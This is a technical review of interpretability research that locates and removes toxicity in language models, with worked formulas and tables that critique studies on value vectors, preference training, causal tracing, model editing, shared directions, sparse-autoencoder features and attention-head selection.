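The experiment tests the direction of neuron 770's value vector, not the neuron itself. Subtracting this direction would reduce toxicity even if the neuron had never been active. Testing the neuron would require ablating it.

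Little or no processing follows the last layer, so the subtraction works much like a partial ban on certain words. It lowers a given word's score by roughly the same amount in every context, and it lowers the scores of obscene words the most. Geva and colleagues found that completely banning a list of words reduced GPT-2's share of toxic continuations on the challenging prompts from 58.5% to 46.9%. Some of the improvement in Lee and colleagues' experiment probably comes from suppressing words in the same way.

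The effect of subtracting a direction earlier in the network is harder to interpret, because it may change later layers' outputs in unexpected ways. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, deliberately trained a single vector to produce four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. A toxic direction that was not trained to do this may well have more consistent effects, but a result at one strength is still weak evidence about its effect at another.

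### What preference training changes

The last row of the table comes from direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each pair of a preferred and a rejected continuation, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

where P is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probabilities. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the rejected one, the expression in square brackets becomes log 4. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

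Lee and colleagues stopped training after about 6,000 of their 24,576 pairs, when the loss on held-out pairs stopped falling. Every set of weights still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, so the toxic value vectors had barely changed. However, their neurons were less active on the challenge prompts.

The activations fell because training had slightly altered many value vectors in earlier layers, and together these changes shifted the residual stream away from the directions that activate the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that most of the individual value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to this shift. They attribute this to the slightly negative activations of inactive neurons, which reverse the direction of what the value vectors add to the stream.

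Because the toxic value vectors are still in the model, someone with access to its weights can undo the suppression.

DPO lowers the activations of these neurons, but Yang and colleagues attribute less than a quarter of the reduction in toxicity to them. DPO was likely to affect these neurons because Lee and colleagues used the same probe to find them and to generate the toxic continuations that DPO trained the model to avoid.

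### Hostility without swearwords

The method depends heavily on the probe, which was trained on human-written comments. GPT-2's continuations of web text may be toxic in ways the probe didn't learn to recognise. The probe also classifies each comment from an average over all its tokens, so it captures what distinguishes toxic comments as a whole. This may differ from the model's state just before it writes a toxic word.

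The vocabulary reading partly answers this objection. The probe's top words are obscene, so its direction is connected with producing such words as well as recognising them. This is probably because the last layer already contains the model's prediction of the next word, and after several insults the model tends to predict another.

A more serious problem is that the vocabulary reading can identify only words that look toxic on their own. "They should all go back where they came from" is hostile, but none of its words would stand out in a list. A neuron that helps produce such a sentence might promote "back" or "they", and a researcher would dismiss it. A researcher can also miss slurs that the model splits into several tokens. Fragments in Lee and colleagues' lists, such as "disgr" and "degener", are easy to complete, but the first fragment of a rare slur might look harmless.

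The opposite error occurs too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the value vector with the seventh-highest similarity to Yang and colleagues' probe promotes "waste", "trash", "garbage" and "junk". They list it as toxic based on GPT-4o's judgments, but the neuron may simply promote words for rubbish.

Reading the lists by hand may work better than grading them automatically. To make GPT-2 less toxic, Geva and colleagues amplified ten value vectors that they had found by manually searching for coherent lists of positive words. This reduced the share of toxic continuations by 47%, compared with only 10% for ten vectors they selected using Perspective API scores. Those searches were for harmless words, but a classifier that scores isolated words could make similar mistakes when used to find toxic ones.

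### Whether a neuron has one main meaning

Calling a neuron toxic because of its top words assumes that it has one main function. Yang and colleagues object that, in earlier research, many neurons responded to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often study sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to separate a model's activations into simpler features.

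Several researchers defended studying individual neurons in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with these autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

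These are preliminary estimates, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, for example, but weakly to steam engines and other voyages. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in a related Qwen model to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single dominant function, though some have several.

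*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. This suggests that a short list of toxic neurons could leave out most of what affects a large model's next word, even if every neuron on the list has a clear meaning. The study didn't test the 90% estimate and doesn't contradict it.

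The choice of texts also matters, as testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. A neuron that seems to deal only with insults on the 1,199 challenge prompts might have another function in medical or legal text. Checking its strongest activations on a broad sample of ordinary text would help show whether it does.

Superposition could also affect the value vectors without affecting the neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where saving space matters more. If this is right, a neuron with one clear function could still have a value vector that overlaps slightly with the toxic direction. This is another reason to distrust neurons that barely make the top 128.

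The most relevant evidence for Lee and colleagues' method concerns neurons' outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" after two prompts that have little in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

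Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes it more reasonable to compare a value vector from layer 12 with a probe from the last layer, at least in newer models. GPT-2 medium is much older than the models in these studies, so a researcher would need to repeat the test on it.

The "John" neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, which reverses its value vector. A search like Lee and colleagues' would miss a toxic neuron that works this way, because its value vector points away from the probe. Yang and colleagues found such vectors in GPT-2 medium, including one in layer 11 that promotes "darn" and other mild swearwords when reversed. Missing them matters little in GPT-2, where activations never fall below about −0.17. But in Llama, Mistral and other models with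 gated MLP blocks, an activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative. A search of those models should therefore examine the value vectors most opposed to the probe as well as those most similar to it. It should also record the sign of each neuron's activation just before the model writes a toxic word.

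## Finding the layers involved and the directions they share

Searching by layer is much quicker than searching by neuron. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons but only 48 layers, so a researcher can test every layer on every prompt. Testing a whole layer also captures the effects of neurons that are individually too weak to appear in any ranking. Some studies that searched by layer point to the first few layers, while others find toxic directions mainly in the middle and late ones.

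### Causal tracing

Das and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that researchers had already used to find where a model stores facts. To trace a fact, a researcher corrupts the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is located in", and then checks which of the original activations bring back the answer "Seattle" when restored.

An innocuous prompt with a toxic continuation may have no subject in this sense, so Das and colleagues split each prompt into short phrases, or chunks, scored each chunk for toxicity with Perspective API and chose the highest-scoring one. The tracing uses three kinds of run.

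1. Clean run. The model reads the intact prompt, and the researcher records its activations and the probability of the first token of the toxic continuation.
2. Corrupted run. The researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the chunk's tokens, which usually makes the toxic token less probable.
3. Restored run. The noise stays, but the researcher replaces the activation at one token and layer with the one from the clean run.

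The restored activation's contribution is the probability it brings back:

indirect effect = P(toxic token in the restored run) − P(toxic token in the corrupted run)

Suppose the toxic token has a probability of 0.40 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.25 in the restored run. The indirect effect is 0.15, half of the drop caused by the noise. Repeating this for every token and layer, and averaging over many prompts, shows where restoring an activation raises the toxic token's probability most.

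Restoring the residual stream at one layer restores everything that earlier layers added to it. To separate the effects of MLP and attention blocks, Das and colleagues also restored each type on its own, ten neighbouring layers at a time. They traced all of the roughly 1,298 prompts that passed their filter for innocuous wording. For most prompts, the MLP blocks had the largest effect in the first six layers. In the one example they print, restoring attention blocks also recovered some of the toxic token's probability, but less than restoring MLP blocks did.

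"The first six layers" is only a rough location, because a group of ten layers centred on the sixth extends to about the tenth. The choice of chunk is also uncertain. The chunks of an innocuous prompt may all have low scores, and the highest-scoring one may not contain the words that set off the toxic continuation. Das and colleagues tried five other choices, including the whole prompt and its last chunk, but kept the most toxic chunk because it seemed the most intuitive.

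A bigger problem is that they report no tracing of harmless continuations. The noise is added at the bottom of the network, so the early layers are the first to process the corrupted tokens. Restoring the output of those layers improves the input to every later layer, whatever the prompt is about. If harmless continuations of similar prompts showed the same early peak, the peak would reflect how the model processes prompts in general and would have little to do with toxicity.

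### Editing the traced layers

Das and colleagues then tested whether the tracing helps choose which layers to change. They used MEMIT, a method for rewriting facts in a model. MEMIT calculates what change to the residual stream would make a chosen word most probable after each prompt, and spreads that change over the MLP blocks of the selected layers. It then adjusts the blocks' weights to produce the change for these prompts while altering their outputs for other inputs as little as possible.

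They tried replacing the toxic continuation with either a canned refusal or the first word of a non-toxic continuation written by ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with perplexity on the prompts in brackets.

| Layers edited | Target: first non-toxic word | Target: canned refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.86% (78.2) | 62.86% (78.2) |
| One random layer | 58.17% (90.3) | 47.53% (88.1) |
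| Several random layers | 45.78% (129.0) | 28.61% (106.1) |
| One random layer from the first 15 | 58.12% (90.2) | 54.10% (91.9) |
| Several random layers from the first 15 | 57.73% (133.0) | 37.37% (133.0) |
| One traced layer | 59.23% (86.3) | 56.24% (88.6) |
| Several traced layers | 57.40% (98.9) | 53.42% (105.6) |

With the canned refusal as the target, editing several random layers cut toxic output by more than half, while editing several traced layers left 53.42% of continuations toxic at almost the same perplexity. When the target was a single non-toxic word, editing traced layers raised perplexity less than editing random ones, but toxicity barely fell.

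The edits to random layers succeeded partly because they broke the model. After one of them, GPT-2 XL continued a sentence about an internet video with "provocative prompts with provocative prompts that were provocative prompts". The canned refusal was about not engaging with provocative prompts, so the edit had apparently pushed the refusal's words into the output. When GPT-3.5 rated the coherence of 1,000 continuations of 100 prompts, the edits to random layers scored 2.73 and the edits to traced layers scored 3.29. Perplexity on the prompts had shown almost none of this difference.

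The 28.61% figure may also depend on which random layers were drawn. Das and colleagues averaged the results for single random layers over five runs, but they don't mention doing so for several random layers. They also tested the edits only on the prompts they had edited, so the results don't show whether the edits would reduce toxicity on other prompts.

Deleting the toxic continuation is closer to a test of where the model produces toxic text than replacing it is. To delete it, Das and colleagues reversed MEMIT's objective so that it made the existing toxic token less probable, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions. They compared deletion with replacement on 100 prompts with ten continuations each.

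| Change | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on prompts | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, random layers from the first 15 | 27.25% | 133.0 | 3.19 |
| Edit, traced layers | 31.27% | 105.6 | 3.29 |
| Delete, random layers from the first 15 | 19.41% | 125.9 | 3.69 |
| Delete, traced layers | 22.25% | 102.4 | 3.82 |

Deletion from the traced layers raised perplexity about half as much as deletion from the random layers. It left toxicity 2.8 percentage points higher, but with 1,000 continuations each, that gap could easily be due to chance. This comparison is the best evidence that the tracing was useful, but it can't show whether early layers are better targets than late ones, because the random layers all came from the first 15.

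These results weaken the claim that toxic memories are stored in the first six layers. If they were, rewriting those layers should have removed more toxicity than rewriting layers picked at random. The results don't rule the claim out, because an edit to a later layer can override what an early layer contributed, and tracing has also been a poor guide to where edits work in research on facts. The tracing does suggest that GPT-2 XL needs its early layers to process the chunk before it can produce the toxic word, but this would be just as true if later layers determined the word, so it doesn't show that the early layers store the memories.

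### Comparing activations on toxic and neutral prompts

A simpler search skips the noise and compares how the layers respond to different prompts. For each layer l, the researcher averages the activations on toxic prompts and on neutral prompts and subtracts one average from the other:

dₗ = average of aₗ on toxic prompts − average of aₗ on neutral prompts

The length of dₗ indicates how strongly the layer distinguishes the two groups, and its individual entries show which neurons or dimensions are responsible.

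Comparing the raw length of dₗ across layers can mislead, because the residual stream usually grows as each layer adds to it, so the same relative difference produces a longer dₗ in a late layer. Suppose dₗ has length 4 in layer 3, where activations typically have length 20, and length 12 in layer 20, where they typically have length 120. Layer 20 has the larger raw difference, but layer 3 has the larger relative one, 20% compared with 10%. A researcher who reported only one of these measures could locate the toxicity in an early or a late layer, depending on the measure.

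Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, used activation differences to find layers and neurons associated with toxicity in five language models. They then suppressed these by scaling activations while the model ran or by slightly changing its weights. Toxicity fell consistently across two benchmarks and 90 configurations. They conclude that early MLP layers encode a disproportionate share of the toxicity, although the pattern varies between architectures. They also scored the output with two safety classifiers and found that using only one underestimates toxicity.

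The agreement with Das and colleagues is encouraging because the two methods are quite different. But activation differences and AurA's ranking both measure how a model responds to text it reads, so the suppression results are better evidence of an effect on the output. They don't show whether the early neurons promote toxic words directly.

### Toxic directions from paired texts

Averaging also hides patterns that vary between texts. If one kind of hostility pushes the activations in one direction and another kind pushes them in a different direction, the average blurs the two. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) kept the difference for each pair separate and looked for several directions at once. Their method, ProFS, used 500 of the pairs that Lee and colleagues had generated for preference training. It has three steps at each layer.

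1. Subtract and centre. ProFS represents each text by one vector and subtracts the non-toxic vector from the toxic one. It then removes the part of each difference that lies along μ, the average vector of the non-toxic texts.
2. Find the main directions. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the centred differences are largest. ProFS keeps the top two in GPT-2 medium and the top ten in larger models.
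3. Remove them from the weights. For each direction d, with a length of 1, ProFS changes every value vector v in the layer to v − (v · d)d.

If a value vector has a dot product of 0.6 with d, the last step subtracts 0.6d from it, which makes the dot product zero. The step does this for every neuron in the MLP block, so the block can no longer change the residual stream along d.

Centring was essential. In GPT-2 medium, μ promotes commas, "the" and other very common tokens, which the model needs for any kind of text. With centring, ProFS lowered the Detoxify score on the challenge subset from 0.480 to 0.268, and perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Without it, the score fell to 0.099, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

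At layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the top two directions promote swearwords and insults. The third promotes words such as "disclaimer" and "statement", and the fourth promotes "nation", "globalization" and "empire". The last two seem to represent topics, probably because the two continuations in a pair can end up on different subjects. Removing ten directions from a larger model may therefore remove some topics along with the toxicity.

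Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in up to half of the pairs, and the directions ProFS found barely changed. ProFS uses singular value decomposition, which adds up squared values, so it doesn't matter that swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of the difference. An average difference would be close to zero with half the labels swapped. This robustness to wrong labels is useful, but it also means that ProFS finds whatever differs most within the pairs, in either direction. Only the words that a direction promotes, or the effect of removing it, can show that it is related to toxicity.

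ProFS edits GPT-2 medium only from layer 11 upwards. Uppaal and colleagues started at a middle layer because earlier research had associated later layers with meaning and early ones with shallower features. Their own tests supported the choice, since editing the higher layers reduced toxicity with the least damage. Each additional edited layer suppressed toxic words a little more, and the combined effect was close to the sum of the separate effects. The tendency to produce toxic words therefore seems to build up gradually across layers rather than come from a single one.

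They also compared their directions with the first update that direct preference optimisation would make to each layer's weights. The overlap was well above that for random matrices and was stronger in later layers, which suggests that both methods work against similar directions there. However, both methods used the same pairs, so the overlap may partly reflect quirks of those pairs.

### Directions that several layers share

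Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, first tested individual toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium. They ranked value vectors by their similarity to a toxicity probe, as Lee and colleagues had done. Multiplying the activations of the most similar vectors by ten quickly raised the Detoxify score on the challenge subset. Suppressing them lowered the score by less than 0.08 from 0.480. Suppressing more of them didn't help and sometimes raised the score again.

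They then changed the signs of the neurons' activations so that the MLP blocks pushed either towards or away from the probe direction. The score rose to nearly 1 when the blocks pushed towards it and fell to nearly 0 when they pushed away. Duan and colleagues conclude that toxicity comes from many neurons acting together, and that a short list of toxic neurons misses most of the effect. The weak effect of suppression supports this well. The sign changes are less convincing because such a drastic intervention would probably ruin the text, and Duan and colleagues don't report perplexity for it. The model could score near 1 by repeating swearwords or near 0 by producing gibberish.

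#### Where the directions promote toxic words

To find the combined effect, Duan and colleagues applied the steps of ProFS to the outputs of the MLP blocks in GPT-2 medium, then took the top direction in each layer and listed the words it most promoted. In layers 1 and 2, these included "Painter", "proper" and "court". In layer 4, they included sexual terms and "kittens". Layers 12 and 14 promoted swearwords, and the last layer, 24, promoted single letters, punctuation and common words such as "the".

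The lack of toxic words in the first layers is weak evidence that nothing toxic happens there, because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. This caveat applies least to the last layer, where the lens should work best. The largest difference between the texts there may be in how they use common tokens, with the toxic direction second or third, so looking only at the top direction would miss it.

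Duan and colleagues next counted how many of each direction's top words were on a list of banned words. The five highest-scoring directions came from layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21, and they were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities close to 1.

Several layers seem to push in almost the same direction. Picking directions by the same word list makes some similarity likely, because directions that promote the same swearwords tend to resemble each other. But in a space of 1,024 dimensions, many quite different vectors could promote the same swearwords most strongly, so similarities close to 1 are still striking. The residual stream can't explain them simply by carrying one layer's contribution forward, because the comparison uses what each MLP block adds.

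Their evidence that this direction is shared by the whole model is much weaker. They took the average activations of layers 1 and 24 on ordinary sentences, added 100 times the direction from layer 14, and found that the top words became toxic. This was almost bound to happen. With E as the model's output matrix, the word scores for the shifted activations are

E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100Ed

If the values in Ed are highest for swearwords, adding a hundred times as much of it will put swearwords at the top for almost any x. The test therefore doesn't show whether layer 1 uses the direction.

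#### Removing the shared directions

Duan and colleagues built GloSS on these findings. The method collects candidate directions from all layers, keeps those that promote the most banned words, and combines them into one small set of directions. It then removes these directions from the value vectors of the selected layers. The table compares GloSS with ProFS, giving Detoxify scores on the challenge subset, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets.

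| Model | Unmodified | ProFS | GloSS | Directions removed (ProFS / GloSS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.480 (29.70) | 0.268 (32.50) | 0.208 (32.31) | 2 / 4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 (13.24) | 0.374 (14.53) | 0.283 (14.52) | 10 / 5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.465 (14.67) | 0.435 (13.83) | 0.352 (14.53) | 10 / 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.425 (7.49) | 0.304 (7.99) | 0.271 (7.95) | 10 / 45 |

GloSS left less toxicity in all four models. In three of them it also removed more directions, which could explain some of its advantage. GPT-J is the most informative case because GloSS did better there while removing half as many directions. Removing the same number of random directions at right angles to the toxic ones had little effect on toxicity and sometimes increased it, so the reduction doesn't come just from deleting part of the space.

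Because GloSS selects directions using a list of banned words, it may have found the direction for swearing and had little effect on politely worded hostility.

Duan and colleagues also varied the first layer they edited. Except in GPT-2 medium, starting later, and so editing fewer layers, left more toxicity but damaged the model less. In Mistral, starting at layer 2 raised perplexity to 231.7, while starting at layer 3 raised it only to 9.7. Shaik and colleagues also point out that interventions in early layers disrupt the rest of the network, and the Mistral result is an extreme example. This disruption makes early layers hard to test by removal, because it can lower toxicity by itself.

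### Sparse-autoencoder features

ProFS and GloSS need pairs of texts to find their directions. A sparse autoencoder provides a large dictionary of directions in advance, and the researcher only has to pick out the toxic ones. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a few active features:

h = σ(Ax + b)

x ≈ h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + … + hₙfₙ + c

A, b and c are learned, and the function σ sets most of the entries of h to zero. Each nonzero entry hᵢ is the strength of a feature whose direction is the fixed vector fᵢ. The formula resembles the one for an MLP block, but these features describe the whole residual stream, regardless of which components wrote to it.

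In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) applied existing autoencoders to GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They fed in a string of profane and derogatory terms and noted which features had the highest activations and which were active on the most tokens. After checking automated descriptions of the features by hand, they kept three to eight per layer. Features active on many tokens worked better than those with the highest activations.

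They tested the features in two ways. Ablation sets a feature's strength to zero. Steering subtracts a fixed multiple of the feature's direction from the residual stream:

new x = x − s × (the feature's highest recorded strength) × f

If the highest recorded strength is 40 and s is 0.5, steering subtracts 20f, even at tokens where the feature was inactive. Ablation subtracts only what the feature was contributing, so it is better evidence about what the model normally does. Steering tests what happens when a researcher pushes the model away from toxic text.

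On the challenge subset, ablation lowered the Detoxify score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 small and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Steering with a single feature had a much larger effect. In layer 5 of GPT-2 small, steering brought the score close to zero when s was 2 or more, but nearly all of the output was already incoherent at s = 1.5. Gemma's score fell to 0.11 at the highest setting, and its text remained about as fluent as before.

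The incoherent version of GPT-2 small did almost as well as the original on most of seven standard benchmarks. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's knowledge survived. The result is also a reason not to rely on benchmarks to detect damage, because a model can rank the answers to a question correctly and still be unable to write a coherent sentence.

The number of features in the dictionary also matters. When the dictionary for Gemma had about 65,000 features instead of 16,000, steering with the best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher on average. The larger autoencoder seems to have split a general toxicity feature into narrower ones, and steering with the sum of the toxic features' directions reduced the gap to 0.01. A researcher who ablated only one narrow feature might wrongly conclude that the layer had little to do with toxicity.

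The study tested only two layers in each model, one near the middle and one near the end, and wasn't designed to compare layers. In Gemma, steering at layer 10 worked almost as well as steering at layer 20. This is consistent with a toxic direction that persists over much of the network, but it doesn't show where the direction first appears. The selection method also favours features that respond to swearwords in the input, so it could miss a feature that becomes active only when the model is about to write a swearword.

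### Why early and late answers can both hold

The methods give different answers partly because they measure different things.

| Method | What it measures | Layers it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Where intact processing of the prompt restores the toxic word | First six of 48 in GPT-2 XL |
| Activation differences | Where toxic and neutral prompts affect the model differently | Early MLP layers, varying by model |
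| Paired directions, read as words | Where the difference between texts takes the form of toxic words | Mostly layers 12 to 21 of 24 in GPT-2 medium |

Given the prompt "You are such a piece of", the model first has to combine these words into something like "the start of an insult". If noise in the early layers prevents this, the later layers lack the information they need to promote an obscenity, so causal tracing finds a large effect in the early layers. But "the start of an insult" is not yet a particular word, so reading the early activations through the vocabulary might produce nothing recognisable. Later MLP blocks turn the information into a push towards specific words, which the paired directions pick up.

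Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Probing*, similarly suggest that the lower layers compute rich information about toxicity and that the upper layers lose some of it when converting it into words. They trained linear probes on every layer of more than 20 models to predict the toxicity scores of prompts and continuations. In six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, information about toxicity peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. The correlation between predicted and actual scores reached 0.83 for prompts and 0.72 for continuations.

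The probes used activations averaged over the continuation's tokens, and the model reads each token back in after producing it. The early layers can therefore detect an insult the model has just written in the same way as one in the prompt, which would explain the early peak for continuations. For this reason, the probes mostly support the claim about reading.

The layer also depends on the type of toxicity. Information about sexually explicit text peaked in lower layers than information about attacks on people's identity, which peaked around layer 7. A single word is usually enough to identify sexually explicit text, while recognizing an identity attack depends more on context. A study that used mainly swearwords might therefore locate toxicity in earlier layers than one that used hostile statements about groups.

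How the early layers use this information is less clear. When Waldis and colleagues skipped layers 2 to 10 of the model OLMo, one at a time, the expected maximum toxicity rose by 2 points on average and by 6.2 for layer 7. They conclude that recognising a toxic prompt helps a model avoid a toxic reply. But Beniwal and Singh reduced toxicity by suppressing parts of the network that they had found mainly in early layers.

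These results don't necessarily conflict. Skipping a layer removes everything it does, including processing unrelated to toxicity, and gives later layers a kind of input they weren't trained on. Scaling down selected neurons is a much narrower change. Skipping some later layers of OLMo would have shown whether the rise in toxicity was specific to the early ones, but Waldis and colleagues tested only layers 2 to 10 to limit compute.

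Some of the disagreement could also come from the models and prompts. Das and colleagues traced innocuous prompts in GPT-2 XL, while the clearest paired directions come from GPT-2 medium. Causal tracing gives a separate result for each token, so it could test within one model the explanation that early layers interpret the prompt and later ones choose the word. If that explanation is right, restoring MLP blocks should help most in early layers at the tokens of the corrupted chunk, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. Harmless continuations of similar prompts would serve as the control, and should show the same pattern without the push along the toxic direction in the later layers.

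## Finding attention heads and the connections between components

Attention heads are the only components that move information between tokens. After the prompt "You are such a piece of", the model predicts the next word from the vector at "of", so anything that "You" and "such" contribute to an insult must reach "of" through a head. A head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, then computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens.

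Language models have far fewer attention heads than neurons (384 heads in GPT-2 medium and 1,024 in LLaMA-3-8B), so a researcher can examine all of them. Deciding which heads matter is difficult, since a head may carry toxic information only because it copied an insult from the prompt.

### Ranking heads by probe accuracy

One way to rank heads comes from research on truthfulness. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted LLaMA-7B to repeat fewer common misconceptions. They fed it 5,918 pairs of a question and a true or false answer and recorded each head's output, z, at the last token. They then trained a separate probe for every head:

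p(answer is true) = σ(θ · z)

Here θ is the probe's learned weights and σ is the logistic function. They trained the probes on four-fifths of the pairs and ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3%.

They then shifted the outputs of the 48 best heads at every step of generation:

new z = z + α × s × d

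The direction d points from false answers towards true ones, s is the standard deviation of the head's output along d, and α sets the strength of the shift. In a comparison of directions, shifting the selected heads along d raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%. Shifting every head raised it only to 35.4%, so selecting heads helped.

To apply the method to toxicity, a researcher trains the probes on toxic and non-toxic text and shifts the heads' outputs towards the non-toxic side. But an accurate probe doesn't show that its head is the source of the information. An earlier component may have written it into the residual stream, where many later heads can read it. When Li, Patel and colleagues trained one probe on the outputs of all the heads together, its accuracy was 84.4%, barely higher than the best single head's, so much of the information about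 truthfulness in the heads was probably redundant.

### Necessity and sufficiency

In *CausalDetox*, Wang and colleagues object that probe accuracy measures only correlation. They instead rank heads by an estimate of the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS).

Suppose we can switch a head on or off. We run 100 prompts once with the head on and once with it off, and record whether each continuation is toxic. The counts below are invented.

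| | Toxic with the head off | Not toxic with the head off |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic with the head on | 20 | 30 |
| Not toxic with the head on | 5 | 45 |

For 30 of the 100 prompts, the continuation is toxic with the head on and harmless with it off, so the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 0.30. For another 20 prompts, the continuation is toxic either way, so the head isn't necessary, and for 45 it is harmless either way, so the head isn't sufficient.

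We can also calculate the two parts separately if we assume that the head's usual state doesn't depend on the prompt. With the head on, 50 prompts have toxic continuations, and switching it off makes 30 of these harmless, so the probability of necessity is 0.6. With the head off, 75 prompts have harmless continuations, and switching it on makes 30 of these toxic, so the probability of sufficiency is 0.4.

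A language model can run the same prompt with and without a head, so both outcomes can be observed. Wang and colleagues consider this infeasible, as it is in medicine, where a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. Testing 1,024 heads on 1,000 prompts would require about a million continuations, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. The result would depend on how the head is turned off, though, because its output is a vector with no single "off" value.

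#### The estimate and its assumption

The *CausalDetox* score uses only recorded activations and the toxicity labels of the texts. For each head, it fits a linear model:

predicted label = β₀ + β · z + γ · c

The label is 1 for toxic text and 0 for non-toxic text, and z is again the head's output. The vector c stands for hidden common causes, such as topic and style, that affect many heads at once. Wang and colleagues can't observe these causes directly, so they infer c with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the heads' activations into 32 numbers, which serve as c, and to rebuild the activations from those numbers.

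For text i, let aᵢ be the head's contribution to the prediction and bᵢ the contribution of the common causes, both measured from their averages. The head's score is

score = (1 / 2s²) × Σ (aᵢ² + 2aᵢbᵢ)

where s² is the variance of the prediction error. If aᵢ is 0.3 and bᵢ is 0.1, the text adds 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15 to the sum. If bᵢ is −0.1, it adds only 0.03. The paper presents the score as a lower bound on the logarithm of the PNS, but the score can be positive, which the logarithm of a probability never is. It is therefore useful for ranking heads, but it doesn't give the probability itself.

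Including c should prevent the mistake in the earlier football example. If football activates many heads and is more common in toxic comments, c should account for the topic, and β should measure only what a head adds beyond c.

This works only if the 32 numbers capture the common causes. If they miss football, a head that responds to football can still score highly. Toxicity may also be one of the main things that the heads' activations have in common. If so, c will capture part of it, and heads that carry the toxicity signal may score too low. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their selected heads could differ from the true causes if the autoencoder fails to capture the hidden factors.

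Even with a perfect c, the label describes a text that the model reads, and a head cannot change whether that text is toxic. The score therefore measures how a head responds to toxic text, as probe accuracy does. Only an intervention can show whether the head helps to produce such text.

#### What happened when they shifted the heads

Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings by shifting the selected heads as described above. The table gives Detoxify scores for LLaMA-3-8B with 36 heads shifted, on the part of PARATOX they derived from ToxiGen.

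| Heads shifted | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 13.01 |
| Top 36 by probe accuracy | 0.208 | 19.42 |
| Top 36 by estimated PNS | 0.183 | 13.02 |

The PNS ranking also gave the lowest toxicity for the other three models and on the other two datasets. The difference between the rankings was often small and at most 0.053. Wang and colleagues shifted 36 heads in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-7B, 18 in Vicuna-7B and 5 in Mistral-7B. They don't report tuning these numbers separately for the probe ranking, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

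A further check used a variant of the method that calculates the shift from similar examples. Shifting 36 random heads this way left toxicity at 0.245, while shifting heads chosen by the probe ranking lowered it to 0.204 and shifting those chosen by the PNS ranking lowered it to 0.173. The heads chosen by either ranking are therefore more useful for reducing toxicity than random ones.

The human evaluation is much weaker evidence. Two of the paper's authors rated the outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which version of LLaMA-3-8B had written them. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 for the original model, 0.203 with the probe ranking and 0.184 with the PNS ranking. Each version received 120 yes-or-no ratings, two for each output, so the gap between the two rankings is about two ratings.

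None of the averages corresponds to a whole number of toxic ratings. An average of 0.184, for example, would require 22.08 toxic ratings out of 120. Some ratings may be missing, or the paper may describe the sample incorrectly.

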